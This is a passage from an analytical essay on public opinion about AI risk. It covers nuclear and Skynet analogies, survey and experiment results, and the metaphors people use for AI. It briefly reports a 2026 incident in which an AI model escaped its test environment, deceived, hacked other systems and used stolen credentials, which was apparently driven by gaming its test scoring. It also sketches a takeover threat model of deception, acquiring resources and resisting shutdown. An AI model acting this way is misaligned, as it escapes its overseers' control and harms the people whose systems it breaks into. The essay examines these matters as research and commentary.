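If AI is compared to nuclear winter, people would have to watch for subtler signs of danger, because they could not wait for an unmistakable warning. The comparison also changes the argument between those who worry about extinction and those who worry about present harms, since present harms become early stages of the larger one. It leads to different remedies as well, because a government that fears a single explosive event will try to prevent it, while one that fears a slow failure has more reason to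 invest in backup systems, reliable news and institutions that can withstand a shock.

Nobody knows how much disruption would be too much, and the same uncertainty applies to nuclear winter. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (May 2026) asked specialists about nuclear wars too small to cause a nuclear winter, and raised the possibility that no nuclear war is small enough to be safe, because a limited one might escalate.

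The essay's criticism of the 2023 statement is only partly fair. Nuclear war threatens humanity as a whole mainly through nuclear winter, so a reader who knows the science would already have included it, as Robock presumably did when he signed. The comparison between AI and nuclear winter is also flawed, because nuclear winter has one cause that governments can prevent, a nuclear war, whereas gradual disruption by AI could have thousands of small causes. Nor does the comparison describe a takeover in which AI systems gain control quickly and on purpose. Nuclear winter is probably also less frightening than a mushroom cloud, though that is a guess.

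### The rules that the comparison suggests

There have been several kinds of nuclear rules, and people have proposed an AI version of each. Most of the difficulties listed here come from the works in Hatz's review.

| Nuclear rule | AI version | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing of power stations | Developers must show that risks stay below set limits | Nobody can fully explain how the systems work |
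| Inspection | Inspectors check data centres and large training runs | Software is easy to hide and changes quickly |
| An international agency | A global body sets safety standards and monitors compliance | Governments disagree about the risks, and private companies lead the field |
| Control of uranium and plutonium | Limits on who can obtain advanced chips | Anyone can copy a released model without owning the chips that trained it |
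| Outright bans | Nobody may build the most dangerous systems, or only an international body may | The same systems have valuable peaceful uses |

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested an AI version of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees nuclear power stations. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI.

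Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the IAEA's inspectors check that they keep the promise. Without a treaty, an AI agency would have little to inspect. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes international limits on computing power, therefore treats the treaty and the agency as a pair and ranks them among the strongest precedents for AI rules that governments could enforce.

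Limits on chips are the idea taken most directly from nuclear policy. In a plan called "Chips for Peace", which Hatz describes, O'Keefe proposes that a group of countries regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict the supply of chips to countries that stay out. The name comes from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. The plan is also open to an old complaint about nuclear rules, that they let some countries have the technology and forbid it to others.

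Nuclear arms control is a limited precedent for banning AI. The Baruch Plan failed, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed five countries to keep their nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from keeping the weapons from spreading. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until those powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

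The nuclear comparison suggests different policies depending on whether people have nuclear weapons or nuclear power in mind. Weapons suggest treaties and prohibitions, while power stations suggest licences, safety inspections and insurance, which are all meant for an industry that will continue. Nuclear liability law, which researchers have also considered as a model for AI, typically makes a plant's operator responsible for an accident but caps what it must pay. Someone who accepts the nuclear comparison could reasonably support either a ban on superintelligence or a well-regulated AI industry, and the heads of AI companies who signed the 2023 statement went on building more powerful models.

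### Nuclear history as a reason for calm

In a February 2026 RealClearWorld article, retired US Army colonel Joe Buccino used the same history to argue against alarm. He complained that people who predict an AI apocalypse never explain how it would happen, and that their warnings make citizens feel helpless. He noted that the world responded with governance to nuclear weapons, which really could end civilisation. Congress created civilian oversight in 1946, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission followed in 1974, and treaties slowed the spread of the weapons. He concluded that AI needs mandatory testing, outside audits and supervision by the agencies that already regulate cars, medicine and finance.

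Buccino's examples support stronger measures than the ones he recommends. He wrote that AI needs no new institutions, but Congress created one for nuclear power in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead of leaving it to existing regulators. The people who built these institutions were not especially calm, and the proposals of the 1940s were considered partly because the bomb had shocked people.

Buccino also called AI "far more manageable" than nuclear weapons because it "has no agency". That claim now looks less plausible. By the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious was asking focus groups about an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

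His article shows that the nuclear comparison does not have to make people more afraid. Listeners who hear that the world has lived with nuclear weapons since 1945 may conclude that it can live with AI as well. Hendrycks wants people to take extinction seriously and Buccino thinks such talk is harmful, but both rely on the belief that nuclear governance worked. Both use it to raise what persuasion researchers call perceived efficacy.

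### How Americans responded to the statement

On 2 and 3 June 2023, within days of the statement's release, Rethink Priorities surveyed American adults online about it. From 2,407 responses, adjusted to represent the adult population, it estimated that 59% agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. When it asked about support instead of agreement, 58% were in favour and 22% opposed. People aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree, but a majority of every age group agreed.

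Most of those who agreed can't have been very worried. An estimated 68% of adults worried only a little or not at all about AI's effects on their daily lives. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. A 15% chance of extinction would be an emergency, so many people who chose such a number probably didn't mean it literally. Worry had risen modestly by early 2025, when Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 adults and estimated that 56% worried only a little or not at all.

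The poll can't show how much the nuclear comparison contributed to the 59%, because every respondent saw the comparison. The researchers also cautioned that people who agree with the statement may not support any particular policy, and that people who reject it may support several.

For the follow-up, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 new participants whether they agreed with the statement and why. The researchers then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into categories. An explanation could fall into more than one category.

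| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many of these people objected to the comparison itself. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad," and another called it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war". A third person, who disagreed because AI could improve daily life, still thought it needed control "like nuclear weapons". Younger participants were more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43.3% compared with 27.8%), and climate change came up often.

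Rethink Priorities concluded that comparisons with other major threats might provoke a backlash. Any backlash seems to have been limited. About 11% of everyone in the follow-up disagreed because they thought other problems mattered more, and some of them were thinking of climate change rather than nuclear war. However, the participants did not represent the whole country, and people are often wrong about why they hold an opinion. In the crime experiments, hardly any readers realised that a metaphor had influenced them. Someone can also think AI is less dangerous than nuclear war but still very dangerous, and the researchers could not tell whether the comparison had made anyone less concerned about AI itself.

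### The missing experiment

Rethink Priorities called for experiments to settle the question, but no published experiment appears to have varied only the nuclear comparison. The closest is a survey in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages about weapons of mass destruction against messages on other subjects, such as jobs and children. Its results therefore can't isolate the effect of comparing AI with nuclear war.

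Trippenbach and colleagues give a reason to expect the comparison to have limits. They discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, which they credit with changing public opinion. Its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions of people could remember the bombed cities of the Second World War. No one has memories of an AI takeover. Mentioning nuclear war might make the dangers of AI more vivid, or it might remind people that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has not destroyed cities.

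An experiment could test this with four versions of the 2023 sentence. One group would read the original, a second would read it without the mention of nuclear war, and a third would read it without either comparison. In the fourth group's version, a plain phrase that sounds about as serious, such as "the worst dangers that humanity faces", would replace both examples. The researchers would need to ask how afraid people were, whether they thought governments could control AI, and which rules they would support. All three questions are needed because mentioning nuclear war might persuade some readers that treaties work, and so raise support for a treaty without making anyone more afraid.

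## Skynet and other machines from film

Many people have watched an AI takeover on screen. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of public opinion in eight countries, cites a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19% of respondents had not seen any of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. A speaker who compares AI to Skynet can therefore rely on listeners to remember most of the story.

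In *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet is a network of American defence computers that becomes self-aware and decides that all humans are a threat. When its operators try to switch it off, it starts a nuclear war that kills most of humanity, and its robots hunt the survivors. In the 1991 sequel, Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, becomes self-aware on 29 August and fires missiles at Russia because it expects Russia to fire back. In later films, Skynet is software spread across thousands of servers, and then an operating system that links people's devices. In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), a different AI called Legion replaces it.

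Journalists have used the films as a label for AI in general. According to Reason's film review *The Terminator*, Sam Altman complained in December 2023 that every article about OpenAI in its early days used the same Terminator photo. More recently, Euronews' *The 'Terminator scenario'* (2026) used the label more narrowly in its headline, for the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity.

### What the name suggests

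Many researchers who worry about a takeover expect it to start differently from the one in the film, with a goal that people have specified badly. Suppose a company trains a very capable system to raise profits, which are only a rough measure of what the company wants. The system may deceive customers because that raises profits, and acquire money and computing power to raise them further. It can't raise profits once somebody has switched it off, so it may also hide what it is doing or copy itself to other computers. If it is capable enough, people could lose control of it even if it never hated them.

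| | What "Skynet" suggests | What these researchers argue |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Malice towards humans | Harm is a by-product of pursuing some other goal |
| Mind | The machine becomes conscious | Ability matters, and consciousness isn't necessary |
| Means | Metal robots with guns | Software can act through networks, money and people |
| Timing | One moment of revolt | Control could slip away gradually |

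The Terminator films are closer to the argument than this table suggests. Skynet attacks when its operators try to switch it off, and resistance to being switched off is one of the behaviors the researchers predict. Unlike a tsunami, Skynet also has a manufacturer, Cyberdyne Systems. The heroes of the second film try to prevent the war by destroying Cyberdyne's research, so the story could support a ban on dangerous research, though the third film weakens that reading by revealing that they only postponed the war. Because Skynet kills most of its victims with nuclear missiles, some of the fear its name produces may be fear of nuclear war.

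In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kellman and Bahr (2026), in the Associated Press article *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, described "Skynet Day" as the new shorthand for 22 July and the alarm over the incident. They wrote that Skynet now looked more like a forecast than speculation, and also mentioned the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* that learn to open a door.

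The comparison has some merit as a description of how AI can get out of its makers' control, but it is less useful for explaining why this happened. The independent evaluator METR later concluded that the AI agents involved seemed to be mainly trying to learn how their test was scored. That sounds much more like a badly specified goal than a machine that hates people.

### "Killer robots" and a list of films

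Before chatbots were common, people argued about film machines mainly in political debates over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots". Defenders of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to scare the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested that accusation on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and wrote about the results for Good Authority, a political science website.

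The experiment varied whether people saw the weapons labeled "killer robots" and when they were reminded of science fiction. Everyone reported which popular films and franchises they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots, half before giving their views on the weapons and half afterwards. If thinking about such films makes people afraid of autonomous weapons, the half who saw the list first should have been more opposed.

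Neither the "killer robots" label nor the list of films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and more strongly so if they had seen the film list first, but this was true only of the most devoted fans. When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their views, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill. Carpenter also found that support for a campaign against the weapons was the same whether its name included "killer robots" or a plain description, although the label did seem to affect how the media covered the campaign.

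The result for the whole sample is good evidence that a passing reminder of science fiction has little effect, but much weaker evidence that the films themselves have had none. Most participants had probably known about the Terminator for years, so any effect on their views would be present in both halves of the sample, and comparing the halves could not reveal it. The finding about fans is less secure than the main result because it rests on a small part of the sample.

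Not all science fiction films are frightening. Duck of Minerva's *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013) pointed out that audiences cheer for armed robots such as Lieutenant Commander Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*. Reading the list of films could have reminded people of Data as well as Skynet.

Opinion may have changed since then, because people no longer need films to picture these weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) describes military AI as a regular part of modern conflict, including in attack drones and systems that help choose targets.

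### Skynet next to a warning

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, used Skynet itself in an experiment. In March 2020 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Each person was also randomly assigned one of four texts:

- Social progress. Some people believe that AI can improve lives, keep people safer and solve many of the world's problems.
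- Pandora's box. Some people believe that AI is dangerous, will disrupt lives and could bring about the end of humanity.
- Both of these, in random order.
- Neither.

Separately, each person saw one of three sets of pictures or none. The first set showed an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. The second showed two real household robots. The third showed the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the murderous AI in a 2015 Marvel film. People then said how much they supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research and banning AI altogether. The researchers reversed the scale for the ban question and averaged the three answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

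| Text | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Social progress | 2.59 |
| Both | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 |

Only the difference between the social progress and Pandora's box texts was statistically significant, with a *d* of 0.17. A warning that AI could end humanity did not significantly reduce support compared with no text. The pictures had no significant effect on their own (*p* = .25), so people who saw Skynet were not reliably more hostile to AI than people who saw Siri.

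The pictures mattered in combination with the texts (*p* = .01). Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read about social progress and saw the smart speaker and Siri. It was lowest, at 2.22, among those who read the Pandora's box text and saw Skynet and Ultron. This gap of about half a point is the largest between any two of the 16 combinations, and it does not isolate the effect of the pictures because the two groups also read different texts.

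Comparing people who read the same text is fairer. Everyone who read the warning averaged 2.41, so those who read it without pictures of the film machines must have averaged about 2.5, much the same as people who read nothing. On these figures, the warning reduced support only when it appeared with pictures of Skynet and Ultron. The reduction was about a quarter of a point, a *d* of roughly 0.3, which would be large for this kind of research. But the result needs repeating, because only about 140 people saw that combination and the researchers had left open whether texts and pictures would interact.

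Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people needed accompanying text to know what to conclude from the pictures. This is plausible, since a picture of the Terminator can illustrate a warning, a joke or an article about films. AI was also less familiar then. According to the University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors* (2020), which describes the same survey, only 27% of Americans had heard a lot about AI.

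The experiment measured support for AI rather than fear of it. Seeing Ultron might have made someone want less AI without making them think a takeover was more likely. The experiment also tested pictures, whereas people who warn about AI usually make the comparison in words. No published experiment seems to have compared "AI could become Skynet" with a plain warning that sounds just as serious.

### People who watch a lot of science fiction

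Seeing a logo briefly is much less exposure than years of watching films, so researchers have also asked whether fans of science fiction think differently about AI. In the March 2020 survey, fans were more favourable to AI than other people. The University of Delaware reported that 67% of frequent viewers thought people should do more to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who did not watch science fiction. This is the opposite of what one might expect if, as Reason's review argues, murderous machines have made people more afraid of AI than they should be. A preliminary study, *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, similarly found that people who had seen more robot films had more positive attitudes to robots.

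The difference in support for AI between science fiction fans and other people shrinks after accounting for their other characteristics. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) found no significant relationship between science fiction viewing and support for AI after adjusting for sex, education, income, politics, religion, trust in science and several other characteristics. They reinterviewed 1,205 participants about six months later, and viewing did not predict whether their support had risen or fallen.

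Viewing did predict change in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the researchers' model predicted support of 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for people who didn't watch it. But among fans, it predicted 1.77 for those who regularly talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues and 2.65 for those who never did.

Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage of AI, which was mostly positive in 2020, made the films' villains seem implausible, while conversations focused on the villains because they are more dramatic. Both explanations are guesses, because the survey did not ask which films people watched or what they talked about. The predictions also describe people at the extremes of each habit. Adding all the combinations to the model explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in people's later views.

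The survey also asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Eleven percent mentioned science fiction, but only 35 people out of 1,936 named the Terminator or Skynet. People who mentioned science fiction were no less supportive of AI than others, after the usual adjustments. Those who mentioned AI's dangers, such as a takeover, surveillance or job losses, were less supportive.

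None of these surveys can show how films affect people, because people choose what to watch. People who already like technology may watch more science fiction, so fans could be favourable to AI even if every film made them slightly more afraid. Researchers can adjust for education or politics, but not for characteristics they didn't measure, such as a childhood love of gadgets. Interviewing people twice helps to establish whether the viewing or the opinion came first, but the same unmeasured characteristics could affect how opinions change.

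The category "science fiction" is also a problem because it includes both Skynet and Data, the benign android in *Star Trek*, whose effects could cancel out. In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, heavier viewers of science fiction were more supportive of technology for uploading human minds to computers, even though episodes of the television series *Black Mirror* have shown uploaded minds in prison or under torture. Frightening stories may also make a technology seem exciting, or people who enjoy such stories may already have been keen on it.

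People who avoid science fiction also know about Skynet from jokes, headlines and conversations. If the films have made nearly everyone a little more afraid of AI, comparing fans with non-fans would miss most of the effect.

### Easy to imagine and easy to dismiss

Films may affect what people can imagine more than what they believe. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. The students were aged 19 to 23, and none were studying science or engineering. They described a very bad and a very good future involving AI and robots, and separately said what they thought would happen.

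Students easily imagined bad futures, such as cities in flames and wars against robots, and many thought of the Terminator first. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." The good futures they described were often vague or limited to robots that washed the dishes. Students brought up science fiction unprompted in 50 of the 60 interviews, including seven of the eight with students who said it had not influenced them.

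But most of the students did not expect these futures. They typically thought films exaggerated a real problem, and tended to place the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. Six called science fiction completely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. A few had reacted against the gloom of the films and become more positive about AI. In the later interviews, students relied less on films and more on their own experience of tools such as ChatGPT.

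The study probably exaggerates how readily films come to mind, because asking someone to imagine a very negative future with robots is close to asking for the plot of *The Terminator*. However, participants in 2026 focus groups also named such films. It is also hard to explain by the question alone why the students described disasters in much more detail than utopias, since the interviewers asked about both.

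Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they sound like film plots, but they did not measure how often this happens. Hardly any of the people who disagreed with the 2023 extinction statement told Rethink Priorities that the fear came from science fiction. This kind of dismissal may be more common in public argument than in private opinion, or people may think it without giving it as their reason.

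Screenwriters choose plots because they are exciting, so an AI takeover in a film is no evidence about whether one will happen. "It's only science fiction" is therefore a poor argument against the possibility of a takeover. Someone who believes in a takeover because of *The Terminator* has no good reason to believe in it, but that criticism doesn't apply to a researcher whose reasons concern how developers train AI systems or what those systems have done in tests.

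However, comparing AI to Skynet makes warnings about AI easier to dismiss. Hatred, sudden consciousness and armies of metal soldiers are the parts of the story everyone remembers, and they are also the least plausible. A critic can explain why they are unlikely and seem to have disproved the whole danger, although the argument about badly specified goals needs none of them. Someone who mentions Skynet to warn about AI may then have to spend the rest of the conversation explaining how the two differ.

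The experiment by Bingaman and colleagues slightly favors the view that film references strengthen a warning about AI, as advocates want, over the view that they make it look silly. People who saw Skynet and Ultron beside the warning were less supportive of AI than people who read the warning without them. If the references had made the warning look silly, the first group should have been more supportive. The result is an average, however, so some people may still have laughed. The text they read also made a serious claim about the end of humanity, and a speaker who offers Skynet in place of such a claim may be less persuasive.

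The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 may also have changed how people interpret the comparison. Vicsek and Pinter finished their interviews seventeen months earlier, in February 2025. Students who thought then that a machine uprising was a century or two away might now expect one sooner. Or they might notice that "Skynet Day" involved no missiles or robots, and conclude that an uprising is still far off.

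## How many people fear an AI takeover, and the images they use themselves

Most Americans say they are concerned about an AI takeover when a pollster brings it up. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025), 69% of adults were concerned about "AI dominating humans". In Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (2025), 85% of the same people were concerned when the wording was milder. Far fewer people mention AI when they have to compare it with other dangers. Only 16% chose it from a list of likely causes of human extinction in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and an estimated 9% of British adults named it when Rethink Priorities gave them no list.

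| Pollster | Question | Place and date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | How concerned are you about "AI dominating humans"? | US, 30 July–4 August 2025 | 1,509 | 69% concerned |
| Verasight | How concerned are you about "loss of human oversight in AI use"? | Same survey | 1,509 | 85% concerned |
| YouGov | Which of these are "most likely to cause human extinction"? (up to three) | US, 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 | 16% chose robots or AI |
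| Rethink Priorities | Which three things are most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years? (no list) | Britain, 31 July–2 August 2024 | 1,452 | 9% named AI |

All these interviews took place before the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, so fear of a takeover may be higher now.

### What "concerned" can mean

The 69% in the Verasight survey combines 21% who were extremely concerned, 20% who were very concerned and 28% who were somewhat concerned. The scale had three answers for people who were concerned, one for people who weren't and one for people unfamiliar with the topic. Someone who had never thought about AI dominating humans before the survey, and found the idea a little unpleasant, would probably have chosen "somewhat". Without everyone who gave that answer, the figure is 41%.

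The 16-point gap between the two Verasight questions comes entirely from the wording, since the same people answered both on the same scale. "Loss of human oversight" probably worries more people because it covers more. It could describe a machine that seizes power or a bank that lets software refuse loans without anyone checking. The 85% is a poor measure of fear of a takeover, though a campaigner could cite it as evidence that nearly everyone fears losing control of AI.

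Confidence in AI also varies with the term used. According to Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey*, 51% of people worldwide have confidence in "narrow" AI, such as translation software and spam filters, but confidence drops when they hear "artificial general intelligence" or "super intelligence". The magazine attributes the drop to dystopian visions of machines beyond human control. Those visions may contribute, but the terms also refer to more powerful systems, which it is reasonable to trust less.

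Polls can give opposite impressions even when they ask the simplest questions. Pew Research Center found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) found more Americans excited than concerned, by 36% to 33%. It would be unwise to treat a difference between the two pollsters' figures as a trend.

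### Extinction, with and without a list

In YouGov's American poll, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic, and 22% a meteor or asteroid. AI, at 16%, was about level with a volcano or tsunami (15%). The 3% who chose a zombie apocalypse roughly indicate how many people don't answer such questions seriously.

Rethink Priorities had British respondents write their own answers in three empty boxes, so that the question wouldn't suggest AI to them. It estimated that 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 25% asteroids or other cosmic events. An estimated 9% would name AI, slightly fewer than would name natural disasters. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, had earlier asked a similar question, and about 7% of respondents in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands named AI.

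In a 2023 YouGov poll, 17% of British adults chose AI from a list of causes, nearly twice the share who named it without a list in the Rethink Priorities survey a year later. The difference is more striking because most people in the YouGov poll seem to have ticked two causes, while nearly everyone in the Rethink Priorities survey gave three, which should have raised AI's share. It did raise the share for climate change, from 38% to 58%.

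Rethink Priorities suggested two explanations. People may find extinction by AI plausible but not think of it until someone reminds them. Or they may think of it but feel silly writing it down, and seeing it on a pollster's list would reassure them that it is a respectable answer. The second explanation would fit the suspicion that films have made people embarrassed to mention a takeover, even though films have also made it easy to imagine.

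Neither kind of question measures how likely people think extinction is. Someone who is terrified of AI but even more afraid of nuclear war, climate change and pandemics would not count towards the 9% or the 16%. The limit of three answers also distorts comparisons between political groups. In YouGov's American poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI, but this may not mean that Republicans fear it more, because 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. In Britain, supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK were the most likely to name AI, and Rethink Priorities suspected the same cause.

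The partisan gap disappears when people rate AI on its own. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that 47% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats thought AI would be highly risky for society.

Views of AI risk differ more by age than by party. In the YouGov poll, 21% of adults under 30 chose AI as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 11% of those aged 65 and over. Eom and colleagues found a similar pattern for risk to society in general (57% of those aged 18 to 25, 44% of those aged 65 and over). Young adults disagreed more with the 2023 extinction statement, but these findings are compatible, since people can worry about AI and still put other problems first.

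### Has fear of losing control risen or fallen?

Two incompatible claims about the trend in concern over losing control of AI both trace back to the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI. In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work at the foundation, wrote that this concern was holding steady at around 60% in various polls. A claim that circulated in 2026, citing the foundation's own survey, was that it had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years.

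That survey is Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), which covered more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. All the interviews took place in June 2025, so the survey can't show a fall over two years and the 67% must come from somewhere else. Comparing the two polls means little unless both asked the same question and counted the answers in the same way. In the Verasight data, for example, 69% were concerned about AI dominating humans, but only 41% were very or extremely concerned. Someone who used the first measure for one year and the second for another would report a sharp fall in public fear even if nobody had changed their mind.

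The claim of stability is not much better supported. Trippenbach and colleagues did not give the wording of the questions behind their 60% figure, and they acknowledged that other polls suggested concern about AI's harms had declined. Their survey also found that 60% of people were worried about AI's effect on human relationships, so a quoted "60%" could refer to either result.

Neither claim establishes a trend in fear of losing control of AI. Polls that repeated a question are more trustworthy, but they cover AI in general. In Pew's polls, the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50%. In Fathom's, concern rose from 30% to 33% over one year, though excitement rose slightly more. These figures make it unlikely that fear of a takeover halved, but they can't rule it out, because people could have become more worried about jobs or schools and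 less worried about a takeover.

### Concern is not the same as priority

When a poll asks about issues one by one, people can say they are concerned about all of them. Fewer issues can have high salience, meaning how important people think an issue is compared with other issues, because some have to rank last. In the Seismic Foundation's survey, people ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among other problems.

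Trippenbach and colleagues argue that an issue's salience affects policy more than public concern does. They say elites and institutions largely decide policy on issues that voters do not rank highly, and that the technology industry lobbies hard. Politicians may be right to expect that few of the 69% of Americans who are concerned about AI dominating humans will vote on the issue.

Google searches show a similar pattern. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but stayed very low overall. The international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on them. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. People search for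 what is in the news, so searches are a better measure of attention than of fear.

AI may have moved up the list since then. GZERO Media (2026) described a poll by the research firm Public First, published in June, of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between countries. Some of the difference from the Seismic Foundation's ranking could come from the question, since asking about the next five years favours problems people expect to get worse. The poll also covered a different set of countries, including Brazil, India and Nigeria, and its "AI development" category includes concerns ranging from lost jobs to extinction.

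Most people who worry about AI probably think first of lost jobs, or something else closer to home than a takeover. When Pew asked Americans who saw high risks in AI to explain why, the most common worry was that it would weaken human skills and connections. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on more than 10,000 Americans, people who thought AI unsafe mainly cited false information, misuse by bad actors and too little control and regulation. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. had people rate 16 concerns for the website Clearer Thinking, and misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* describes widespread fear in Britain about jobs and society, though people were somewhat less worried about their own jobs.

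Eom and colleagues found that 49% of Americans considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 24% considered it that risky for themselves. An AI takeover would harm respondents too, so those who see a large risk to society but a small one to themselves probably have other risks in mind.

Another result from the same survey may help explain why a takeover seldom comes first. About 42% of respondents agreed that AI systems such as ChatGPT "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33% disagreed. People who believe this have little reason to fear a takeover, although they may well fear the humans giving the instructions. This belief is harder to hold after the events of July 2026 than it was in October 2025.

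### The metaphors people choose

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to describe AI in their own words, rather than respond to a pollster's wording. They recruited about 1,000 people a month through Prolific, a website for online studies, in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. Participants answered the question "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" by completing a sentence that began "AI is like" and giving a reason.

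The researchers blocked copying and pasting and discarded 276 answers that closely resembled ones written by ChatGPT, which left 11,790. Software sorted most of these by meaning into 50 groups, which the researchers merged by hand into 20. About a tenth of the answers did not fit any group.

| Share of answers | Metaphors |
|---|---|
| 10% each | Tool, brain |
| 9% | Search engine |
| 8% each | Assistant, robot |
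| 7% | Computer |
| 5% each | Library, force that shapes the future |
| 4% each | Genie, mirror, child |
| 3% each | Synthesizer (something that combines ingredients, like a chef), teacher |
| 2% each | Friend, living thing, animal, unexplored realm |
| 1% each | God, character from folklore |
| 0.5% | Thief |

Cheng and colleagues also used software to score how warm each answer was, by comparing its meaning with lists of words that people associate with warmth or coldness. Thief was the only metaphor whose average score was cold. It accounted for just 57 answers, which were typically about plagiarism or stolen jobs, not a takeover.

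The share of people who see AI as a threat must be higher than 0.5%, but Cheng and colleagues did not calculate it. The groups are a poor guide because frightening answers ended up in groups with harmless names. One person compared AI to a tsunami because "it hit suddenly and spread out fast", and this answer was grouped under unexplored realms, along with the ocean and outer space. In the god group, someone called AI the biggest threat to our existence "besides nuclear proliferation". The robot group includes both the Terminator and Wall-E, the lovable rubbish collector from the 2008 Pixar film. Other people mentioned a runaway train, the Antichrist and the golem, a creature of Jewish legend that turns on its maker.

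The examples that Cheng and colleagues published don't include Skynet, though someone may have named it in the full set of answers. Comparisons to storms or bombs were probably rare. Comparisons to thieves formed a group with only 57 answers, so storms and bombs would probably have formed their own groups if hundreds of people had named them.

However, the question was about how AI works, which discouraged such images, because a calculator or a search engine is a more natural answer than a tsunami. Asking what AI will do to the world might have produced many more images of disaster. Cheng and colleagues describe their sample as matching the American population in age and education, but people aged 65 and over made up less than 3% of it in every month, and about two-thirds of participants had at least a bachelor's degree.

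Over the period, people's metaphors for AI became friendlier. The share that made AI seem human rose by 34% and the average warmth score by 41%, while the competence score fell by 8%. Comparisons with friends, teachers, assistants and gods became more common, and comparisons with computers and search engines became less common. Comparisons with robots also increased, but that group includes both Wall-E and the Terminator, so the increase doesn't show whether people were picturing friendly robots or threatening ones.

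Metaphors for AI became warmer while Pew's measure of concern stood well above its 2021 level. Perhaps the same person thinks of the chatbot that helps with their emails when asked how AI works, and of unemployment or fake videos when asked about society. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of survey research, similarly notes that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it but can be more concerned about certain risks.

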